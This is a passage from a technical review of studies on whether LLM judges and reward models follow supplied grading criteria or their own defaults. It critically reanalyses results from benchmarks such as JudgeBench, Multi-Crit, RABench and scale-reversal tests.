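share of wrong answers passed = (1 − P_c) × P_+.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives P_c, and P_+ follows. GPT-4 Turbo has a P_c of 0.87 and a P_+ of 0.69, so it passes about 9% of wrong answers. Llama 2 70B has a P_c of 0.66 and a P_+ of 0.99, so it passes about a third of them. Most judges had a P_+ well above 0.5, so their errors are mostly wrong answers that they passed.

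Thakur and colleagues conclude that small models are more lenient. The average marks partly support this, since the smallest Llama in each generation gives higher marks than the 70B version, but Llama 2 13B gives lower marks than Llama 2 70B. The P_+ values don't support it, since Llama 3 8B has a lower value (0.74) than Llama 3 70B (0.90). Some of the published estimates also conflict with the marks. For example, JudgeLM's estimates (0.68 and 0.19) imply an average mark of about 54%, but its actual average was 74.5%.

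P_+ measures a judge's default, meaning what it does when it isn't applying the standard, only if every error is a weighted random guess. The statistical model behind P_+ assumes this, but a judge that misunderstood certain answers would produce the same numbers.

Human graders were instructed to fail under-specified answers. For example, one question asks for the Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, and the answer "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" doesn't specify which Edward, Mary and Elizabeth. GPT-4 Turbo failed only 33.9% of under-specified answers and Llama 3 70B only 23.3%, although both caught more than 96% of answers that named a wrong person or thing. The standard judge prompt didn't include the rule about under-specified answers, so the judges were following their own default when they passed answers that the human graders' rule would fail. This is the single-answer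 equivalent of a conflict pair.

### Longer guidelines

Thakur and colleagues did try adding that rule. They tested four prompts of about 45, 58, 245 and 301 tokens. With the two short ones, the judge only has to decide whether the answer is correct given the references. The 245-token prompt adds guidelines, for example that an answer must contain all the information in the reference. The longest prompt gives rules with examples. Under those rules, the judge should fail "December" if the reference is "December 20", accept extra information unless it's wrong, and accept wordy answers.

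For GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, agreement with people changed little across the four prompts, rising slightly as the guidelines got longer. For the other judges, it fell with longer prompts. Thakur and colleagues suggest that weaker judges can't follow many instructions at once, and that the stronger judges' default standard for a correct answer already matched the guidelines.

This comes closer than JudgeBench to testing whether judges follow supplied criteria, because the instruction changes while the answers stay the same, but it still has two problems.

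The longer prompts contradict themselves. The 245-token version instructs the judge to evaluate an answer as "True" or "False" and then to output only "correct" or "incorrect". The 301-token version also requires one of those two words, but then allows "maybe correct" if the judge is unsure. Small judges may have had trouble with the format rather than the grading rules. Thakur and colleagues didn't test prompts that were longer but no more detailed.

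All four prompts also describe nearly the same standard. Thakur and colleagues call the better judges "difficult to 'steer'" in their conclusion, but a judge that follows the guidelines should give steady verdicts when the standard barely changes, and one that ignores them would too. The under-specified answers could have shown which GPT-4 Turbo was doing. If it marked 34% of them wrong without the rule and 90% with it, it was following the rule; if the figure stayed near 34%, it was following its default. The paper reports overall agreement for each prompt but not this breakdown.

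### Dummy answers

Another test replaces the exam-taker with a dummy that gives the same kind of answer every time. One dummy copies a reference answer word for word, so it's always right. The others reply "Yes", reply "Sure" or repeat the question, and are always wrong. Judges were good at rejecting the repeated question. Several, notably Llama 2 70B, marked many of the "Yes" and "Sure" answers as correct. Some also marked answers as wrong when they were identical to a reference.

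When a judge marks an exact copy of a reference answer wrong, lack of knowledge is hard to blame, because matching two strings requires no knowledge of the subject. Thakur and colleagues guess that judges accept "Yes" and "Sure" as correct because they sometimes grade one of the references instead of the answer, which would mean they are confused about the task.

Other cases look more like judges following their own defaults. Some small judges gave different verdicts when the references were reordered. For example, Llama 2 7B marked "Granite City", a nickname for Aberdeen, correct under one order and incorrect under another. Thakur and colleagues also report, with an example but no rate, that small judges sometimes graded from their own knowledge instead of the references.

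### What predicts position bias

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on MT-Bench and DevBench, a set of software development tasks. Each judge compared answers from about 40 models with a fixed baseline answer, in both orders. Repeating a sample of the prompts three times showed that the capable judges' position bias was not random, but the same judge could favour the first answer on one task and the second on another.

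In a regression on the results, the gap in quality between the two answers strongly predicted whether a judge kept its verdict after the swap. The length of the prompt and answers had only a weak effect.

Part of the quality result comes from how the measure is defined. Shi and colleagues define the quality gap as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, and they count a flipped verdict as half a win, so flips pull the win rate towards 50%. If a judge flips on 40% of a model's pairs, the win rate can't exceed 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the gap can't exceed 0.3 even if the model wins every other pair. Close answers may well be harder to judge consistently, but this regression probably overstates the effect.

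Shi and colleagues used the benchmarks' own prompts almost unchanged, so their study does not directly show how far judges follow supplied criteria. It is still relevant to choosing conflict pairs, in which different criteria favour different answers. The answers in such pairs may be similar in overall quality, and the order of the answers is most likely to decide the verdict when their quality is similar.

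### From an accurate judge to a faithful one

High scores on these tests invite an inference about criteria in general:

1. The judge picks the correct answer on almost every pair.
2. Its prompt made correctness the criterion.
3. So its verdicts are the ones the criterion requires.
4. A judge that gives the verdicts its criterion requires is applying that criterion.
5. A judge that applies one criterion will apply others.
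6. So the judge will follow whatever criterion it receives.

The first premise holds for the best judges of 2026 on JudgeBench. The second premise is false for the bare prompt and only partly true for Arena-Hard, but better wording would fix that.

The argument fails at premise 4. Two judges could each be able to identify the correct answer on 95 of 100 pairs, even if one follows the criterion and the other ignores it and always prefers the answer it takes to be correct. Both score 95% when the criterion is correctness, so the test can't distinguish them. If the criterion changes to "choose the answer that contains a mistake", as it might for a teacher collecting flawed solutions for an exercise, the first judge still scores 95% and the second scores 5%.

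Premise 5 would be doubtful even if premise 4 held. Developers train models to give correct answers themselves, whereas criteria such as "prefer the shorter answer" or "ignore tone" may conflict with that training.

Low accuracy also doesn't show that a judge is unfaithful to the supplied criteria, because it may try to apply the correctness criterion but be unable to solve the problem. Similarly, the judges that Pan and colleagues tested were able to apply the rubric but misread the answers.

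A judge's accuracy limits where its faithfulness can be tested, because reversing the criterion is informative only on pairs where the judge can tell which answer is correct. For GPT-4o in 2024, that was at most about 57% of JudgeBench by the both-order score, and some of those correct judgments may have been lucky guesses. A judge that gets 96% of the pairs right could be tested this way on nearly the whole set.

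## Whether verdicts change when the criterion changes

When a judge model's defaults match the supplied criterion, its verdicts are the same whether it applies the criterion or follows its defaults. Changing the criterion can help show which it is doing. Since 2024, researchers have changed criteria by adding detail, asking about different qualities in turn, reversing a rule and renumbering the scale. Few of them also recorded what the judge would choose without any criterion, so readers usually have to infer how far it followed its defaults.

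### More detailed instructions

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, gave judges increasingly detailed instructions for the same answers and checked whether the scores moved closer to human ratings. They used eight collections of summaries, stories, conversations and problem solutions, which people had rated on 34 qualities, from fluency to surprise. The judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 with three prompts:

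- With the generic prompt, the judge only knows that it should score the quality of the answer.
- The second prompt adds the name of a criterion, such as "logicality", but no definition.
- The full rubric defines the criterion and describes each score. For logicality, a 1 means that the story is "full of absurd things".

They also calculated a score that needs no prompt, the answer's perplexity:

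perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over the answer's tokens),

where p is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the task and the tokens before it. An answer has low perplexity if the model would have been likely to write it. Perplexity therefore measures how closely an answer resembles the text the model learned to produce, and no instruction about criteria can affect it.

The table gives the correlation of each score with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

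| Judge | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.333 | – | – | 0.266 |

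The generic prompt doesn't name a criterion, so a story gets the same score, apart from noise, whether that score is compared with human ratings of coherence or of surprise. GPT-4 Turbo's scores under this prompt still have a correlation of 0.414 with human ratings, which is 88% of the correlation it reaches when given the full rubric. Once the prompt names the criterion, adding its definition and score descriptions barely improves GPT-4 Turbo's correlation.

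GPT-4 Turbo may still have used the rubric. Good stories tend to be good in several ways at once, so one overall score will correlate with every criterion. And like the longer trivia guidelines that Thakur and colleagues tried, the rubric mostly spells out a standard the judge may already apply. The rubric raised the correlation more where the criteria were unusual. On TheNextChapter, a collection of stories, the average correlation rose from 0.193 with the generic prompt to 0.340 with the full rubric, while on the news summaries of SummEval it rose only from 0.345 to 0.376. We would expect this pattern if judges follow the rubric but their own standards usually match it already.

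Murugadoss and colleagues included perplexity because they suspected that judges' scores might reflect a liking for familiar text. Perplexity did match human ratings better than the full rubric for Mistral and Prometheus 2. For readability it reached 0.731, against 0.341 with the full rubric. But this is weak evidence for their suspicion. If judges were simply rewarding familiar text, their scores should track perplexity, and the paper compares both with human ratings instead of with each other. (For harmlessness, perplexity has a correlation of exactly 1.000, which more probably comes from a handful of examples than from perfect judgement.)

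The smaller of the two Llama 3 judges gained more from the rubric. Moving from the generic prompt to the full rubric raised the 8B model's correlation by 0.096 and the 70B model's by 0.068, which cut the gap between them from 0.043 to 0.015. On trivia, by contrast, Thakur and colleagues found that weaker judges did worse with longer guidelines.

### Several criteria for one pair

The right verdict on two answers can change when a judge is asked about a different quality, whereas adding detail to a criterion leaves it roughly the same. When the right verdict does change, a judge that always prefers the same answer will be wrong on some qualities. *Multi-Crit*, published in November 2025, tests this with multimodal judges, which read images as well as text. Its 425 prompts include photographs to describe, users' questions about pictures, and visual problems in maths and science. Judges can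 therefore also make errors by misreading a picture, which can't happen in text-only tests.

Nine doctoral students compared the answers on one criterion at a time, with three students to each comparison. The possible criteria for open-ended prompts are completeness, visual grounding, factuality, creativity and clarity. Those for reasoning problems are visual grounding, logic, factuality, exploration and efficiency. In 315 of the 425 prompts, the students preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. The judges also see one criterion at a time, so they never have to weigh one against another. A separate benchmark, TradeoffBench, covers such tradeoffs.

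The benchmark has three metrics:

- Pluralistic accuracy is the share of answer pairs on which the judge is right about every criterion.
- Trade-off sensitivity covers only the pairs on which the human labels conflict. A judge passes if it picks different winners for at least two of the conflicting criteria, whether or not it picks the right ones.
- The conflict matching rate takes every two criteria that favour different answers and counts how often the judge gets both right.

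Suppose people prefer A for completeness and factuality but B for clarity, and the judge picks A for completeness and B for factuality and clarity. The judge fails on pluralistic accuracy because it disagrees with people on factuality. It passes on trade-off sensitivity because it picks A for completeness and B for clarity, as people do. It scores one out of two on the conflict matching rate because it matches people's preferences on completeness and clarity but not on factuality and clarity.

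A judge fails the trade-off sensitivity test on a conflicted pair only if it names the same winner on every criterion. If its verdicts differ at all, then at least one criterion that favours A and one that favours B must have received different verdicts. So 100% minus trade-off sensitivity is the share of conflicted pairs on which the judge named the same winner throughout. The table gives that share, and the conflict matching rate, for 12 of the 25 judges.

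| Judge | One winner throughout, open-ended | One winner throughout, reasoning | Both criteria right, open-ended | Both criteria right, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 35.4% | 16.5% | 43.1% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 34.0% | 15.6% | 44.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 21.1% | 38.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.9% | 16.5% | 42.3% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.5% | 24.1% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
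| InternVL3.5 38B | 35.9% | 24.8% | 33.7% | 47.7% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 37.9% | 30.3% | 32.3% | 39.2% |
| InternVL3 78B | 43.7% | 32.1% | 32.5% | 39.5% |
| InternVL3 8B | 38.8% | 33.9% | 30.3% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 39.3% | 22.9% | 35.5% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63.9% | 33.9% | 17.3% | 25.6% |
| UnifiedReward 7B | 83.5% | 78.0% | 8.4% | 13.2% |

Even the best judges picked the same winner on every criterion in about a third of the conflicted open-ended pairs. Random guessing would do this on 25% of pairs with three criteria and 12.5% of pairs with four, and the prompts average about 3.4 criteria. Random guessing would also get both criteria right 25% of the time, but 11 of the 25 judges scored below that on open-ended prompts. Random mistakes can't explain scores that low, so those judges were repeating a verdict from one criterion to the next.

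The stronger judges look different on reasoning problems, where o4-mini got 80.9% of individual verdicts right. If its errors on different criteria were independent, it would get both verdicts right 65.4% of the time (0.809 × 0.809) when two criteria conflict. The actual figure was 65.8%, so the conflict did not add errors. On open-ended prompts, the same calculation predicts 48.5% for o4-mini, and the actual figure was 43.1%, which suggests a modest tendency to choose the same response whichever criterion is supplied. For UnifiedReward, it predicts 30.4%, and the actual figure was 8.4%. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figures include pairs without any conflict.

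A judge may pick the same winner under every criterion for reasons other than its default view of which answer is better. For example, it may always pick the first answer. *Multi-Crit* did not test judges without a criterion, so it can't show what their default verdicts would be. It also excluded every pair on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed about overall quality, and most pairs in which one answer was much longer. Defaults should be strongest on those pairs, so an unfiltered set might well show judges following their defaults more often.

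The conflict matching rate rose more with model size in Qwen2.5-VL than in InternVL3. Between 7B and 72B, Qwen2.5-VL's rate doubled on open-ended prompts and rose by 20 points on reasoning. Between 8B and 78B, InternVL3's rate rose by 2 points on open-ended prompts and did not improve on reasoning. InternVL3.5's rate rose by 1 point on open-ended prompts and 9 points on reasoning between 8B and 38B.

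Training a model to be a judge didn't reliably help either. UnifiedReward, a version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B trained on overall preferences, names a single winner far more often than the original model. R1-Reward, trained from the same model, does so less often than the original on open-ended prompts (54.4%) but slightly more often on reasoning (37.6%). Three other versions of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which reinforcement learning had made better at maths and charts, also became less sensitive to trade-offs.

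### Principles for reward models

Conventional reward models adapt less easily to a change of criterion because training fixes their preferences. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set out to build a reward model that takes its standard from a sentence in the prompt, which they call a principle. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. One example is to favour clear, concise language without jargon.

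Their benchmark, RABench, uses 50 of the principles. For each prompt, ten language models wrote answers that tried to follow the principle. Four models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then scored and ranked the answers, and a program kept the longest ranking that at least three of the four supported. Two people checked each ranking, and only rankings that both accepted were kept. This left 1,002 rankings, which contain 31,806 pairs of answers.

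In the same paper, Yu and colleagues ran a test on RM-Bench, an older benchmark with correct and incorrect answers in different styles. The correct answer is presented more elaborately in the easy pairs, while in the hard pairs it is plain and the wrong answer is detailed and well formatted. They supplied a principle that puts factual correctness above style and length.

| Judge | RABench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
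|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (also labelled RABench) | 82.5% | 85.7% | 69.5% |
| RewardAnything 8B | 81.9% | 89.4% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (also labelled RABench) | 80.7% | 80.4% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (also labelled RABench) | 72.8% | 59.3% | 58.4% |
| FsfairX reward model | 71.4% | 87.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.3% | 76.4% | 74.4% |
| GRM 3B reward model | 64.8% | 90.8% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% | 72.1% | 50.3% |
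| Skywork 8B reward model | 63.0% | 89.3% | 52.6% |

RABench accuracy overstates how far a judge follows the principle, because some answers are better than others under almost any principle. In one of the paper's experiments, a version of RewardAnything trained and tested without principles still ranked 67.4% of pairs correctly, more than GPT-4.1 Nano did when given the principle.

The 67.4% also gives a rough upper limit on default-following. If this version's choices stand in for RewardAnything's defaults, 32.6% of pairs are conflict pairs. The full model is wrong on 18.1% of pairs. Even if all of those errors fell on conflict pairs, its default-following rate would be 18.1 ÷ 32.6, or about 56%, and the true rate could be far lower. The stand-in is imperfect because the two versions were trained differently.

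The only comparison by size within a family on RABench is between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest model in that series, which scored 18.2 points lower. This gap probably overstates the effect of size, because GPT-4.1 helped to write the answer key and its own preferences carried a quarter of the weight in deciding what counted as right. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same advantage, though it seems to have helped Gemini little. Gemini also scored only 36.6% on RM-Bench's maths pairs, well below chance, so something other than its judgement may have lowered its results, perhaps output that the scoring program couldn't read.

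RM-Bench is the better evidence on defaults. The principle tells judges to ignore presentation, and a judge that did so would score equally well on easy and hard pairs. GPT-4.1 scored 16.2 points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones, and GPT-4.1 Nano scored 21.8 points lower, so good formatting still swayed both. Qwen3 8B scored only 2.0 points lower. The conventional reward models had much larger drops, but some scores in the table come from earlier papers, so those models may never have received the principle. No run omitted the principle, so we can't tell whether Qwen3 followed it or was already little affected by formatting.

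Training can make an 8B model better at following principles. Yu and colleagues made RewardAnything by training Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 examples, using the 150 principles that aren't in the benchmark. This raised accuracy on RABench from 71.3% to 81.9%. Supervised training on the same data, in which the model imitates the reference rankings, lowered accuracy to 62.3%.

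### Opposite criteria

The cleanest way to change a criterion is to reverse it. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) introduced a dataset of over 20,000 samples that does this. Each sample has a prompt, two answers and a context that determines which answer is better. The samples come in pairs with the same prompt and answers but contexts that reverse the preference. A judge that ignores the context gets one sample in each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores exactly 50%. GPT-4 Turbo generated the samples with prompts designed to make the right choice clear, so vague criteria can't explain a low score, but the test is also fairly easy.

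Bagaria and colleagues (September 2026) tested reversals on single answers judged against a pass/fail criterion. They had noticed that a small classifier could often predict a judge's verdict from the text of the criterion, without seeing the answer. This might only mean that some criteria are harder to meet than others, so they ran two experiments to find out. Both used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians, and the judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024.

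In the first experiment, the criterion stayed the same and the answer changed. Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge got both right in 186 of the 493 pairs (37.7%). It gave both answers the same verdict in 219 pairs (44.4%; the paper prints 39.6%, which doesn't match its own counts) and got both wrong in the other 88 (17.8%).

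These counts imply that the judge passed 59% of the answers written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it. Random guessing would get both answers right in 25% of pairs. Either the judge could barely tell the answers apart or Mistral-7B had often failed to write what it was told to, although the researchers did inspect the pairs by hand. Because the criterion never changed, the 37.7% mostly reflects how the judge read the answers and is weak evidence about whether it follows its own defaults.

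The second experiment kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed as expected for 16.8% of answers written by Gemma 7B and 32.2% of those written by Llama 3.1 8B. At first sight that is a dreadful result, far worse than anything in the other studies. The breakdown makes it harder to interpret:

| Verdicts on the original and the reversed criterion | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
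|---|---|---|
| One met, one violated (expected) | 168 | 322 |
| Both violated | 824 | 646 |
| Both met | 8 | 31 |

In nearly all the failures, the judge found both criteria violated, which can be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions seeing a doctor violates both the original criterion "advises the patient to see a doctor today" and the reversed criterion "advises the patient not to see a doctor today". The verdict would have to change only if the reversed criterion were a strict negation, "does not advise the patient to see a doctor today". Mistral-7B was instructed to reverse the intended criterion, and it could have produced either kind of reversal.

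The cases in the "both met" row must be errors by the judge, since no answer can meet a criterion and its opposite. They make up 0.8% of Gemma's cases and 3.1% of Llama's, so the true failure rate is between 0.8% and the published 83.2% for Gemma, and between 3.1% and the published 67.8% for Llama. The judge answered "violated" in about 91% of its verdicts on Gemma's answers, which could be a default that ignores the criterion or a fair assessment of a weak model's medical advice.

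Bagaria and colleagues also did no repeat run to measure noise, and their paper lists a temperature of 1 for all its models. They deny that model capacity is the problem, but results from a single 7B judge can't settle that. In the test by Jia and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, a smaller but newer model from the same family, chose the answer its criterion favoured in 78.6% of the cases where the human vote went the other way. However, that test offered only two answers, which makes it easier to choose the right one by chance.

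Safety judges respond more readily. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), several judges received a strict policy and then a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, almost always in the expected direction. As a control, the researchers moved a policy's exceptions to a different place in the text without altering its meaning, which raised the flip rate by 6% to 9%. The smallest effect of changing the policy was more than three times the largest effect of rearranging it, which suggests that judges can mostly distinguish the two, although the paper concludes that they can't. Unchanged verdicts aren't necessarily failures either, because plenty of content is harmless, or dangerous, under both policies.

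A constitution would be a natural source of opposite criteria, and the results would matter for training methods like Anthropic's, but a brief search found no test that gives opposite constitutional principles to a wide range of judges. *C3AI* (2025) includes a small check on one judge, Llama-3-8B. It tests ten principles with 50 handwritten examples, each pairing an answer that the principle favours with one that it doesn't, shown in both orders. Llama picked the favoured answer 90.0% of the time when given the matching principle, and 77.1% of the time when given a principle written for a different question. *C3AI* attributes the second figure to the principles often applying to the other questions as well. Llama may also have preferred those answers regardless of the principle, and a run with no principle would help to separate the two explanations.

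Some prompts encourage judges to fall back on their own defaults. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) prints instructions for a judge that decides which of two texts better follows each rule in a list. The judge may answer "None" only if a rule truly can't apply, and when uncertain it should "choose the one that fits better overall". A judge that is unsure about a rule would therefore be following its instructions if it chose the text it generally preferred.

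### A reversed scale

Kim and colleagues (November 2026) reversed the numbers instead of the criterion. Their normal rubric has 5 for "excellent" and 1 for "very poor", and the reversed one has 1 for "excellent" and 5 for "very poor". The standard of quality is the same in both, so a judge that reads the rubric should write a different number and mean the same thing by it. To compare the two, they convert the reversed score back:

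converted score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score,

which is 6 − s on a five-point scale and 11 − s on a ten-point one.

Take a summary that a judge considers good but not excellent. It scores 4 on the normal scale. On the reversed scale the judge should write 2, which converts to 6 − 2 = 4, and the scores agree. If it writes 4 out of habit, this converts to 2, and they don't. (A 3 converts to 3, so the test can't catch a judge that ignores the reversal on middling answers.)

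To allow for the noise floor, the judge also scores everything a second time with the normal rubric. The scale-reversal deficit is

deficit = (share of scores that match between the two normal runs) − (share that match after reversal and conversion).

On SummEval, Gemma 4 31B repeated 97.7% of its scores in a second run under the normal rubric and 80.8% after the scale was reversed, a deficit of 0.169. GPT-5.4 repeated 81.9% after the reversal but only 86.2% in the second normal run, so its deficit is 0.042. The reversed runs alone would make the two judges look equally faithful to the scale.

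| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench (ten-point) | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
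| GPT-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

Of the 35 deficits, 34 are above zero, and 30 exceed 0.02, the margin that Kim and colleagues treat as practically important. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma have by far the largest deficits. GPT-5.4 has low deficits on every benchmark except MT-Bench, where only GPT-4o-mini and Gemma do worse.

The low figures for the OpenAI models are less certain than they look. The four open-weight judges scored the full benchmarks, but the paper doesn't state how many answers the other judges scored. The reported rates suggest that the OpenAI models scored far fewer. GPT-5-mini's two rates on JudgeBench, 0.817 and 0.833, equal 49/60 and 50/60, and the other figures for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench and RewardBench also fit 60 answers. Their figures on BiGGen-Bench fit 120. The full JudgeBench, RewardBench and BiGGen-Bench sets have 1,240, 1,600 and 2,780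 answers. With 60 answers, a single changed score moves the deficit by 0.017. GPT-5-mini's deficit of 0.017 on JudgeBench has a 95% interval that reaches 0.133, almost as high as Gemma's result. GPT-5.4's deficit on JudgeBench is zero, but it changed more than a quarter of its scores there when nothing in the prompt had changed.

Qwen3.5 122B has a larger deficit than the 27B model on four of the five benchmarks, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that size doesn't help. But those four differences are small, between 0.011 and 0.030, and on JudgeBench the 122B model's deficit is smaller by 0.033. The 122B model also uses only about 10 billion parameters per token (the "A10B" in its full name), so it's debatable whether it counts as the larger model.

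The deficit counts every mismatch equally, whether a score moves by one point or lands at the wrong end of the scale. A large deficit could therefore mean that a judge sometimes reads the scale backwards, or that it becomes a little stricter when low numbers are good. The prompts may also confuse the judge. The printed versions instruct it to assign "5 (top score)" only when it can hardly find a flaw. The paper doesn't print the reversed version, but if that line didn't change, the reversed prompt contradicts itself.

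The test measures a default about numbers, the habit of treating 5 as good. A judge could score every answer by its own taste and still have no deficit, as long as it used the scale it was given. But the two kinds of failure may be related. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their largest deficit on coherence or relevance and their smallest on consistency, which a judge can check by comparing the summary with its source. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on the familiar meaning of the numbers when they have to make up the standard themselves. They offer this as a hypothesis, and it doesn't fit the result for safety, which has fairly explicit rules but was the second most affected capability on BiGGen-Bench.

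Averaging the normal score with the converted one raised accuracy in 17 of 21 settings on the paired-answer benchmarks, usually by less than 3 points. Part of that gain comes from scoring twice. Kim and colleagues compared the mixed average with the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs, and it did not clearly beat both in any of 20 settings.

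## How judges weigh criteria when the rubric leaves the weights open

Most rubrics name several criteria without ranking them. When the criteria favour different answers, a judge that must pick a winner has to supply its own weights.

In the campus example from Pan and colleagues, replies A and B are each better on two of the four criteria. If A's two criteria weigh 0.35 each and B's weigh 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swap the weights and B wins by the same margin. In general, let x be +1 for a criterion that favours A, −1 for one that favours B and 0 for a draw, and let w be the criterion's weight. Then

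A's lead = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

A rubric supports a winner only if the same reply leads under every set of weights the rubric allows. Here one reply's lead over the other ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, depending on the weights, so the rubric supports neither reply.

Pan and colleagues call such a pair a conflict. The term "split pair" avoids confusion with the conflict pairs defined earlier, where the criterion does require a winner.

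When a judge names a winner on a split pair, its own preferences enter the result. This is a failure to follow the supplied criteria only if the prompt forbids weighing one criterion against another. If the prompt asks for a winner and sets no weights, the judge is filling a gap in the instructions and disobeys none of them.

### Overall verdicts that track style

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how judges weigh five criteria that the prompt defines but doesn't rank: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 user questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The judge compares the answers on each criterion, using five steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and then gives an overall verdict on the same scale.

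The table shows how closely models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged over four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Standard deviation across judges |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.040 |
| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Safety | 0.727 | 0.147 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | 0.128 |

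Feuer and colleagues expected judges to weight the criteria equally, but conclude that judges reweight them and almost ignore some. They call this an implicit bias, a term they use both for preferences the instructions leave open and for those that violate the instructions. Since the prompt never asked for equal weights, judges that weight the criteria unequally would be filling a gap in the instructions.

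The correlations also don't measure weights. Suppose three models score 1, 3 and 5 on completeness and 4, 3 and 2 on conciseness, and a judge averages the two. The overall scores are 2.5, 3 and 3.5, which have a perfect positive correlation with completeness and a perfect negative one with conciseness, even though the judge weighted both equally. Longer answers tend to be more complete and less concise, so a similar effect could explain the low figure for conciseness. The problem with safety is different, because most of the models had nearly identical safety scores, leaving little variation to correlate with the overall score.

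In a second, more direct test of the weights, Feuer and colleagues altered all of the top-scoring model's answers in one way at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. The model's score fell by 8% when the wording was repetitive, 13% when each answer had one fact changed, 63% when the answers were compressed as far as possible, and 96% when the tone was sarcastic.

This result may not mean that the judge puts tone far above truth, because the alterations differ in size. Sarcasm runs through a whole answer, while the factual error is a single change that the judge may not have noticed. Penalizing sarcasm is also consistent with the rubric, which calls for a friendly tone unless the user specifies otherwise. The penalty for compression is harder to defend, because according to the prompt, short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, and the model that compressed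 the answers had instructions to keep every factual claim.

### Schematic adherence

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, turned from models' average scores to single verdicts. They asked how well a judge's five criterion scores predict its overall verdict on the same pair, using the regression

overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error.

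The b's are the weights that fit the judge's verdicts best. The share of variance explained is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences between each verdict and the average verdict).

They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines criteria in a more complicated way. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two versions' R² values.

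| Judge | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39 to 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10 to 0.13 |

On average, about 55% of the variance in overall verdicts remained unexplained. (The paper also reports that DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores explain as little as 6.8%, but that comes from the simpler regression alone. By the paper's own definition, the lowest adherence is 9.5%.)

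These figures differ from the 2024 result, where style alone tracked the overall score almost perfectly, because the 2024 correlations compare whole models, and averaging over hundreds of questions cancels much of the variation in single verdicts. When Feuer and colleagues applied their regression to Arena-Hard's final rankings, the simple version explained 99.8% of the variance and the complicated one 100%. The perfect fit means very little because the complicated version has 21 coefficients and no set of models in the study has more than 12 members. With one point per model, it would fit almost any scores perfectly.

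A judge can have high adherence without assessing the criteria separately. If it decides from an overall impression that A is better, then writes "A is better" under all five headings, its criterion scores predict its verdict exactly and its adherence is 1. There are signs that judges do some of this. In one of the study's settings, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. The judges also produced all six scores in a single reply, and scoring a criterion on its own changed the scores greatly, though the ranking of models stayed much the same.

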